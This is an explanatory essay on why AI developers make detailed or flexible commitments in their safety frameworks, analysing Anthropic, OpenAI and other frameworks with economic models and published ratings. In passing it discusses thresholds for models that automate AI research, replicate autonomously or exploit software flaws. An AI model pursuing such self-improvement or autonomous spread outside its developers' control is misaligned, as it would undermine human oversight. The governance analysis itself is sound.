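# Why AI Developers Do or Do Not Make Detailed Commitments in Their Safety Frameworks

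## What safety frameworks promise and what makes a promise checkable

A safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer sets out how it will look for severe risks in its most capable models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. The risks are mostly large-scale, such as help with biological weapons or with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments, which take the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place". An outsider can tell whether the developer has kept such a commitment if X and Y are defined precisely enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have written some commitments that precisely and others so loosely that no conduct would count as a breach,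 often within one document.

The idea for responsible scaling policies (RSPs) came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a published framework as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. Publication was voluntary at first, but California law now requires it of large developers.

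### The parts of a framework

A developer starts with a threat model, a plausible path from what an AI system can do to severe harm. The three threat models METR found most often were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. For each threat, the developer names a capability threshold, the level of ability at which further duties begin. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it gives people with basic training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could have done with the tools of 2021.

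Developers use evaluations to test whether a model has reached a threshold. A tester who prompts a model badly will underestimate its abilities, so seven of the twelve frameworks also address how to draw them out fully.

Frameworks also describe safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief could run without any filters, and others limit what users can get from the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and a model at Critical, the upper level, needs safeguards even during development. On 1 September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected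 systems without a person guiding each step. Many frameworks also commit the developer to pause if the safeguards are not ready. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight.

Someone has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that at OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' systems already pose.

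The last part is publication. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report, its assessment of the overall risk from its models, every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is dated August 2026, so readers can check whether the next one appears by the end of February 2027.

### Six questions to put to a clause

METR's tallies record only whether a framework contains an element. All twelve frameworks address accountability, for instance, but METR's definition of that element includes "intentions to implement" oversight, and an intention is hard to break. A commitment is checkable if an informed outsider could recognise a breach. This depends on what triggers the duty, what the company must do, by when, who decides, who verifies, and what allows an exception.

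A promise is easiest to check when its trigger is a date, and harder when the trigger is a level of ability, even if the developer puts a number on it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to reach its threshold for automated AI research. One is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Anthropic defines a doubling as two years of baseline progress in one year. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, effective scale grows ninefold, and a doubled year means growth of about 9 × 9 = 81 times. This trigger is hard to check because part of the baseline is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe directly once AI is helping.

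Using a number greatly narrowed the argument over whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but did not end it. Zinner (2026) traces the dispute in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In August 2026 Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

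OpenAI uses the phrase "sufficiently minimized" for the result it must achieve, but doesn't say how to measure it. Anthropic promises to share each final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, which someone could check by counting the recipients.

Deadlines make small lapses visible. Anthropic's policy page includes a list from October 2024 of cases in which the company fell short of its first RSP (Anthropic, 2026). In one case, it finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. Anthropic reported the lapse itself and judged the risk minimal, but the delay counted as a lapse only because the policy set an interval. The company then lengthened the interval to six months.

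Safety frameworks nearly always leave decisions to the company, and their wording can leave even the internal procedure open. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a description of its safety process from 18 November, determinations about safeguards "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so skipping that review would not be a breach.

Commitments that are worded equally firmly can differ in how easily outsiders can check them. When Anthropic finds that a staff member's report of noncompliance is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, it "will promptly notify the Board" and "may provide public notice". Anthropic must therefore tell the board, but if it didn't, outsiders would find out only if someone inside spoke up. Outside reviewers can do some of this checking, on terms that the company helps to set. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information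 from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

An exception can undo a framework's other commitments, though a company can make the exception itself checkable. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". An outsider could check the public acknowledgement but would struggle to check the other conditions. The clause may not last, since OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026. Rewriting is the broadest exception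 because it can change any commitment. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its RSP in under three years, each with an entry in a public changelog.

### Two clauses on external review

RSP 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains one firm clause and one discretionary clause on outside review of Risk Reports. It was apparently still in force in mid-November, when Zinner found no entry newer than the August Risk Report on Anthropic's policy page. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reported that the company was considering an update.

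Anthropic's section on external review opens with a discretionary commitment to "work toward a practice of seeking comprehensive, public external review". It also makes a firm commitment to, at a minimum, "complete a full external review process" whenever a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version.

| Question | Firm clause | Discretionary clause |
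| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers the duty? | A report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and the redactions keep readers from judging its conclusions | Nothing in particular; it is a standing aim |
| What must the company do? | Give at least one outside reviewer the report, with only legally necessary redactions, and ask for published findings | "Work toward" a practice |
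| By when? | Reviewers get the report within a week of the board; Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days | No date |
| Who decides? | Anthropic judges the model; the scaling officer, chief executive, board or Trust judges the redactions; the Trust approves the reviewer | Anthropic |
| Who verifies? | The public can see whether a review appears; staff who read the full report can object if Anthropic understates the redactions | Nobody could show a breach |
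| What allows an exception? | None in the clause, but no duty arises if Anthropic concludes that the model falls short of the threshold | It needs none |

The firm clause applies only if its trigger is met, and events in November left it unclear whether it has been. Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of expectations. The day before, in the documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The duty of review applies to reports that cover a highly capable *model*. The wording does not make clear whether meeting the threshold by forecast makes any existing model highly capable, and Anthropic could probably argue it either way when the next Risk Report is due.

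Anthropic has used the discretionary clause. METR reviewed the automated-research section of the August report when Anthropic had not designated any model as crossing the threshold, so the automatic duty did not yet apply. But if there had been no review, nobody could have pointed to a broken promise under either clause.

### Detailed, binding and demanding

People may call a framework "strong" because it is detailed, binding or demanding, but these properties have little to do with one another. A framework is detailed if it specifies actions, measures and dates precisely enough for a reader to tell whether the company has done what it promised. It is binding if the company has given up the option of not keeping its promises, either by making them without qualification or because a court or regulator could enforce them. It is demanding if keeping the promises would take substantial work or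 cause real delay.

A promise can have one of these qualities and little of the others. Anthropic promises that it "will regularly conduct an internal review" of how it implements the RSP. This is binding, but "regularly" could mean almost anything and a review could take little work. The same document makes a very demanding recommendation that any developer whose AI can automate research should make a strong argument that neither state-backed attackers nor the company's own most privileged insiders could use the model to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic writes of its industry-wide recommendations as a whole that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests or safeguards would be enough. Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was more binding on this point, describing the policy as a public commitment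 not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Promises that are detailed but offer little else are just as easy to find. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in a post that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anyone with access to the internal dates could check whether it did. But the wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days he recommended in the same post, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's recent measures as voluntary first steps that it hopes to formalise over time.

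A detailed and demanding goal can also be effective without being binding. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public safety goals that the company expressly says are not hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways to get round a model's safeguards, that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the measure of success and a target date of 1 January 2027. The company had only "moderate confidence" at the outset, but marked the goal complete on 6 October 2026. It assessed the result itself, by comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

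A legally binding framework may be weaker than a voluntary one. Anthropic handles its statutory duties in documents separate from its voluntary RSP. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's draft federal AI bill, that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than the RSP and has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally.

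### Who pays for detail

Detailed commitments limit what a company's leaders can do later and expose them to embarrassment over lapses as short as three days, but may also lead people to trust them. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that rivals grew interested in the practice once a few candidates had given them that reason. He has a stake in this account, and the practices he means may not be framework commitments. But if candidates do choose employers this way, a company would benefit from making promises that outsiders can verify.

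Safety staff do most of the work of meeting a framework's commitments. Anthropic found that its three-month testing schedule pushed teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over thorough ones. But a public goal also helps these staff by making the organisation do work it would otherwise postpone. Anthropic gives this as a reason for publishing its Roadmap, since the work can require sacrifices from several parts of the company and conflict with its commercial priorities.

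Product teams mostly lose from detailed commitments. OpenAI concedes that its new safety requirements slow releases, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Rivals gain time when a competitor keeps a promise to wait. They may also gain information; Anthropic said that some of its redactions removed material that could speed up other developers. Regulators get wording that they can borrow or hold a company to. The public gets a chance to notice a broken promise before harm follows, but bears the risk if a badly chosen requirement has drawn safety staff away from more useful work.

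People disagree about whether detailed commitments are worth these drawbacks. Supporters say that outsiders can trust only what they can check, and that a fixed requirement makes a company prepare in time. Those who favor flexibility answer that nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards will matter, so a company should explain its reasoning openly and stay free to change course. Others think that a company cannot bind itself, however it words its promises, if it can rewrite them under pressure from competitors. They think only law or outside bodies with power over the company can bind it.

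## The case for detailed commitments

People who favour detailed commitments say a company should decide in advance when it will hold back a dangerous model, in wording precise enough for others to notice if it breaks its promise. Such a promise is easy to make while the model is a year away. Once the model exists and a rival is about to release something similar, the company will have strong reasons not to wait three months for better safeguards.

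### Tying one's own hands

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that giving up an option can leave someone better off, because others then have to plan around what that person can no longer do. The standard example is an army that burns the bridge behind it. Because the army can't retreat, its threat to stand and fight becomes believable, but only if the enemy knows the bridge is gone.

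Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a well-meaning planner with no enemy runs into a similar problem. Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, and announces that it will never pay for dams there. If people build anyway, the government will do best to protect them, so people who foresee this ignore the announcement. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is best at the outset but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though the planner's aims and information haven't changed. Kydland and Prescott recommended rules that are simple enough for anyone to see when a policymaker departs from them, and hard to change except in an emergency. A developer can write rules this simple into its framework, but it usually keeps the right to change them.

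The same thing can happen inside an AI company. Suppose it has promised to hold a model until certain safeguards work, but its staff expect the executives to release it on time anyway. The sales team signs up customers for the launch date, and nobody moves engineers onto the safeguards early. When the date arrives, the safeguards aren't ready and the launch has become harder to delay, partly because people expected the company not to wait. If staff believe the promise, the product team has its own reason to get the safeguards built. Supporters can point to ASL-3, a set of protections against misuse and theft that Anthropic first activated in May 2025, as a requirement that pushed the company to get safeguards ready.

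### What precise wording does to the cost of a breach

A simple model shows why detail matters. Let C be the company's loss from keeping its promise, R its loss if others recognise a breach, and q the chance that they recognise one. A company that cares only about these losses keeps its promise when qR is at least C.

In a hypothetical case, keeping a safety promise would delay a release and cost the company $300m, while a recognised breach would cost it $1bn in departing staff, lost contracts and harsher treatment by governments. If the company has promised to "take appropriate measures before release", outsiders will struggle to show that it didn't. With a 10% chance that a breach is recognised, the expected loss from a breach is $100m, so the company breaks the promise. If it has instead promised not to release until a named outside laboratory has tried for 30 days to get round its filters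 and failed, a breach is much easier to recognise. With a 60% chance of recognition, the expected loss is $600m, so the company keeps the promise. The break-even chance is 30%, which is the $300m cost of delay divided by the $1bn cost of a recognised breach.

People can recognise a breach only if the facts come out and clearly amount to one. Suppose the facts come out six times in ten under either wording. If the precise wording then leaves no room for doubt, q is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If only one in six such cases is clear under the vague wording, q is 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1. Better drafting can't raise q above 0.6 here, because it doesn't make the facts more likely to come out. The precise wording changes the company's decision only when the delay needed to keep the promise would cost between $100m and $600m. If the delay would cost less, the company keeps the promise under either wording, and if it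 would cost more, the company breaks it under either.

By the same figures, a company that expects to want a way out should word its promise vaguely. Under pressure, it will pay $300m to keep the precise promise or an expected $100m for breaking the vague one, so vagueness saves it $200m. If the promise costs almost nothing to keep without pressure, a company that puts the chance of pressure at 10 per cent gives up an expected $20m by being precise, and one that puts it at 80 per cent gives up $160m. If being believed is worth $50m to each of them, the first will choose the detailed wording and the second won't. Outsiders could therefore learn something about a company's expectations from how it words its promises, years before those promises are tested.

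This works only if people reward the precise promise and not the vague one. If both promises earn $50m, both companies should be vague. People within a company can also have different aims. Its safety staff may want a high q because they expect the executives to want to break the promise later.

### Who rewards detail

Supporters mention potential recruits most readily as the audience for detailed commitments, and Amodei's account of why people joined Anthropic fits their view. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, also write that companies often respond to public assessment, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. They make the point in passing and with little support. Of the four works they cite, three concern companies in general and one is a study of contraceptive knowledge among schoolchildren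 in Nigeria, presumably included by mistake. A safety researcher weighing a job offer can read a framework critically and ask friends inside whether the company follows it. An engineer from another field is more likely to know only that the company has a framework and a good name, so companies get part of the hiring benefit just from a framework that looks detailed.

Customers probably care even less about the wording. A business that builds its products on a model wants the developer to protect its data and keep the service available. It has some reason to value a specific security commitment, although a security certificate might satisfy it just as well. A precise promise to withdraw a model under stated conditions may even count against the developer, because the customer would then want a second supplier.

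Detailed commitments are useful to regulators. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company commits to a specific measure, it becomes harder for others to call that measure impractical. A developer that has already adopted the measure might also want it required of everyone. But a regulator that only checks whether a document has the required sections rewards documents that merely look thorough, and laws that fine companies for breaking their own frameworks give them a reason to promise less.

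Detailed commitments help a company's evaluation, security and product teams plan in a way that vague ones don't, because the teams know which result triggers which safeguard. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) warns that gaps in risk coverage can open up when a company doesn't clearly assign responsibilities. It also calls for protecting the people who carry out the framework from interference by, for example, the product team. An internal manual could provide much of this, but executives can't quietly drop a requirement that has been published and read by outsiders.

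A developer that fears being overtaken will hold back more willingly if it believes that its rivals will too. It is also the hardest audience to convince, because its staff know where to look for loopholes. A precise commitment from a rival might reassure it where a vague one should not, but the developer would also learn the conditions under which that rival will stop.

Most people who might reward a careful framework will never read one. Alaga and colleagues hope that public grades can tell these people which frameworks are good. Many AI companies want to be seen as responsible, so a poor grade from a respected source might push them to improve, and competition for the best grade could become a race to the top. One reason the paper gives for having outsiders do the grading is "safety washing", in which a company claims that its framework is better than it is.

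### What close readers found

The rubric by Alaga and colleagues has seven criteria, which graders mark from A to F with the help of 21 indicators. Credibility and robustness concern whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company is likely to follow it, and transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders can judge both. Precise wording is part of transparency, and graders are meant to penalise text that two people could read as different promises. Alaga and colleagues don't consider precision sufficient, because a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else "would not be praiseworthy". For this reason they advise against a single overall grade.

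Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, gave twelve frameworks overall scores. They scored each framework from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored risk identification, analysis and treatment, and another scored governance. Two others then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

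In the March 2026 version of Stelling and colleagues' assessment, Anthropic scores highest at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33, G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, at 24, Meta at 21 and Google DeepMind at 20. Cohere scores lowest at 8, and the median is 18. These scores are low, but the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. A more useful comparison is with a hypothetical company that copied the best of the twelve companies' clauses on each criterion, which would score 51 per cent, nearly three times the median.

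| Part of the framework | Median score | Best existing clauses combined | Example of a specific clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | G42 promises yearly external audits of its compliance |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | Amazon names the encryption standards it uses |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | xAI breaks the design of a biological or chemical weapon with AI into five steps |
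| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% | OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement includes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies need no new science to be specific. Banks and airlines have long had risk officers and internal auditors, yet nine of the twelve AI developers scored zero for having an executive risk officer. In risk analysis, even the best clauses combined score only 28 per cent. No developer promises, for example, that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to get round a model's safeguards will succeed. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies haven't adopted known governance practices, whereas the practices needed for risk analysis may not exist yet. If they are right, scientific uncertainty is a fair reason for vague risk thresholds, but it does little to excuse companies for not saying who can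 stop a release.

Another result from Stelling and colleagues fits the qR sum quite well. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five they count as leading in capabilities. The leaders may have something to learn from these companies, but Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies further from the frontier face less pressure to carry out what they write. If a company doesn't expect to build a dangerous model soon, C is small and the company loses little by making detailed commitments.

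Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks use discretionary phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", even for actions as serious as pausing development. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". No framework scored above 50 per cent on whether the company has a clear policy of halting development when safeguards fall short. Developers also tend to promise to develop safeguards without saying which ones. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may be sensible when nobody knows what will work. They conclude that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own learning than for outsiders who want to hold it to account.

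The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately marked "we may consider" below "we will". They also checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company could score well with a threshold set far too high. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third. The scores are also becoming outdated, since they cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which preceded the rewrite of February 2026. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) shows that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI also released new versions in 2026. The new versions may not score higher, because 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced across successive versions weakened, removed or relocated a commitment.

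A later assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. These letter grades can't be converted into SaferAI's percentages, so they don't show whether the frameworks have improved. The institute's criticisms are familiar, though. It says that companies are publishing fuller frameworks with "weak teeth", which sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

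### How companies kept the White House commitments

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House give some idea of what happens when the wording is loose. Fifteen companies made the eight commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous uses, protect model weights, watermark audio and images, and report publicly on capabilities and risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) splits the commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase from the original text. A company got one point for each indicator if its public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the phrase said. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on about 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

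OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent and Apple lowest with 13, and the average was 53. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 for the other companies. Protection of model weights had the lowest average of any commitment, which Wang and colleagues put at 17 per cent in their summary and 23 per cent in their results. The figures differ because they list Palantir among eleven companies with a score of zero but credit it with 100 per cent in a chart.

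A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, not that they found a breach. Only one of the eight commitments was to report anything publicly. Wang and colleagues regard this as the central design flaw, because the companies made their promises in public but nobody set up a way to monitor what they did or tell the public about it. The researchers recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would count as meeting it, fit each company's role in the industry, and come with regular public reports.

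Some of the individual points show how little a vague promise can exclude. The companies had committed to "protecting children". Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although they noted that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing, because the wording gave them no basis for anything stricter. The 92 per cent average for watermarking is misleading because half of the companies made no audio or image models and so passed without doing anything.

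However, detail alone did not ensure that companies kept their commitments. One commitment was to reward outsiders who report flaws, or to include AI systems in an existing programme of this kind. This is fairly specific, and because such a programme has to be public to work, its absence is easy to notice. Eight of the sixteen companies still scored zero. In terms of qR, the chance of a breach being recognised (q) was probably high and the consequences (R) close to zero, because the commitments carried no penalties and few people were looking. Supporters of detailed commitments therefore have to assume that someone will impose serious consequences for a recognised breach.

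### Words and conduct

The obvious objection to this scoring is that it rewards good writing. In SaferAI's study, a company that made impressive promises and ignored them would score higher than one with careful internal practices and a short framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that public scores may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

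There is a little evidence that companies with higher-rated safety frameworks also behave better. Eight companies appear in both SaferAI's study and the White House study, if Google and Google DeepMind count as one. Anthropic and OpenAI lead the eight on both measures, NVIDIA and Cohere come last on both, and the rank correlation is about 0.86. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the White House study also relied on what companies had published, and large companies with big policy teams publish more of everything.

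The better reply is that outsiders need a precise text to compare a company's words with its conduct. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Critics could point to the broken promise because the promise was clear. xAI had also included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework, and Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations exceeded them. The final version, published a month after the model, omitted the thresholds. xAI may have had other reasons for the change, but a company that wanted a lower q would have done the same.

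Better wording won't help much when outsiders can't see what a company does. The clearest case is the security of model weights, because publishing everything about how a company protects them would make them easier to steal. Alaga and colleagues suggest audits by independent experts who see confidential material and interview key staff. Such audits take more time than a survey of experts, probably cost more, and depend on the company's cooperation.

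## The case for flexibility

People who favour flexibility doubt that a company can tell, a year or two ahead, which promises will be worth keeping. Holden Karnofsky makes the fullest case for this view. He worked with METR on the original idea of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in 2023, then joined Anthropic and led the rewrite that became version 3.0 of its RSP. He explains his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), which he posted in a personal capacity on 24 February 2026, the day of the rewrite. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025 and thinks it is an improvement, though he expected many readers to accept it as a sad necessity.

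### Promises that age badly

Karnofsky argues that any rigid commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the company foresaw the future well enough, but harder to do the right thing if it didn't. He accepts that vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning, but he now thinks good binding commitments are harder to write than he once believed.

A badly chosen requirement can hinder safety work as well as waste money. Much of the work it creates falls on the employees who care most about safety, and takes them away from what should be their priorities. Staff who find a requirement unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose. Karnofsky calls this "goodharting", after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Burdensome requirements with little benefit can also turn people against safety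 policies in general.

For these reasons, Karnofsky wants companies to get the most risk reduction they can per unit of "business pain". Suppose a company will accept twelve weeks of delay a year for safety. One demanding safeguard might use all twelve weeks and remove 10 units of risk, while six modest ones might take two weeks each and remove 4 units apiece, or 24 in total. By Karnofsky's reasoning, the company should choose the six. He acknowledges that this fits his broader view that small improvements matter and that disaster isn't almost certain without dramatically better measures. Someone who thinks that removing fewer than 100 units leaves the world about as badly off will care much less about the difference between 10 and 24.

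Anthropic's early rules provide some evidence for flexibility. Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a model would have needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards once it could replicate and adapt autonomously (roughly, keep itself running and spread without human help). According to Anthropic's changelog, the company decided in October 2024, thirteen months later, that these abilities, at the level it had first set, didn't require ASL-3 safeguards. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further tests. It also dropped a rule about using 1 per cent of computing power to draw out a model's abilities, because new research can make such methods outdated.

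The first RSP had also called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the models Anthropic tested and a dangerous one. Anthropic later admitted that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions of this kind and that it had used rough predictions. This is the best of the three examples, because a company can't keep a promise to measure something it doesn't know how to measure, however hard it tries. In the other two, the company bound by a rule decided the rule was wrong. It may have been right, but a company that simply found the rule inconvenient could have written the same changelog.

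An if-then commitment loses much of its precision when nobody can tell whether its condition has been met. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic also said that capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

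The safeguards were also a problem. Anthropic had left those for its higher safety levels largely undefined and expected to fill them in later. It came to think that a company might be unable to build them alone, and cited a report in which the research organisation RAND calls its top standard of security against theft "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Google DeepMind allowed for similar uncertainty from the start. When it introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, it called the framework exploratory and said it expected significant changes as it learned more about risks and evaluations.

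### Who fills in the blanks

Lawyers have long argued over when to write a precise rule and when to leave room for judgement. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers settle this before people act if they write a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, but leave much of it until afterwards if they write a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply, so it is usually the better choice when the same situation comes up thousands of times.

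A frontier developer releases only a few major models a year, and each may differ from the last in ways that matter for safety. Kaplow's reasoning therefore gives some support to a standard like the one in Anthropic's recommendations, under which a developer should make a "strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. But a developer usually decides for itself whether its argument is strong, whereas a court decides whether a driver has broken a standard against excessive speed.

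The economics of incomplete contracts deals with this problem. A contract is incomplete if it doesn't say what should happen in every possible situation. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that who holds the residual rights of control, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, then matters a great deal. Under a safety framework, the company keeps nearly all of these rights, while people outside it bear much of the risk. Someone could accept everything Karnofsky says about foresight and still want the company to hand some of its discretion to others. Anthropic gave up a little discretion in April 2026, when it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to require an external review of a Risk Report, although the review may be private.

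### Foresight and trust

A small calculation shows when a rigid promise does better than flexibility. Suppose a company promises to make its model weights much harder to steal before it trains its next generation of models. With probability p this turns out to be the right use of its effort and brings a benefit B in reduced risk. Otherwise it does harm C, because the security team has spent a year on theft while a worse danger went unattended. (C here is a loss of safety. In the earlier sum about breaking promises, it was the company's own loss from keeping one.)

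A company that is bound by the promise acts in both cases and achieves pB − (1 − p)C on average. A flexible company waits to see. If the action turns out to be right, it acts with probability d, and if the action turns out to be wrong, it never acts, so it achieves pdB. Rigidity wins if

p(1 − d)B > (1 − p)C.

The left side is the benefit lost when a flexible company fails to do the right thing. The right side is the harm done when a rigid company does the wrong one. With B = 100 and C = 60, the results are:

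| Chance that the promised action is right (p) | Average result of the rigid promise | Flexibility wins if d is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 84 | 0.93 |
| 0.7 | 52 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.40 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who thinks a company would do the right thing unprompted 60% of the time should prefer a rigid promise when p is 0.7 and a flexible one when p is 0.5. If p is below 0.375, the promised action does more harm than good on average, so a rigid promise is worse than none, even for a company that would otherwise do nothing for safety.

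People may disagree about rigid promises because they disagree about foresight (p) or trust (d), or because they have different promises in mind. Supporters of detailed commitments can point to clauses about who can stop a release, where p is high. Karnofsky is mostly concerned with security for models a generation or two away, where p is much lower. He is also writing about a company that he believes has many sincere people.

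The calculation favors the rigid promise by assuming that the company keeps it. Karnofsky doesn't believe that any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP. He expects a company with little real interest in safety to abandon the promise as soon as it becomes burdensome. Let k be the chance that a company keeps a rigid promise, whether or not the promised action is right. The promise then achieves k times the figure in the middle column. If k is no higher than d, flexibility is always better for any p below 1, because the rigid company does the right thing no more often than the flexible one and is the only one that ever does the wrong thing.

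A rigid promise is therefore worth making only if it substantially changes what the company does. When p is 0.7, k has to be at least 1.35 times as large as d (70/52), so a company that would do the right thing unprompted half the time would have to keep its promise about two times in three. When p is 0.5, k has to be at least two and a half times as large as d. Precise wording and the threat of embarrassment are reasons to expect k to be higher than d, but they may not raise it that much.

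A company that is free to choose its safeguards can also spend a year on the wrong one. The calculation assumes that this never happens, which biases it further against rigid commitments.

### Goals within reach

Karnofsky still wants public goals to act as a forcing function. He thinks they work best when they are ambitious, achievable and "robustly beneficial", meaning that the work will still look worthwhile if circumstances change. He suggests that a runner in a five-kilometre race will finish faster by aiming for a personal record than for the world record.

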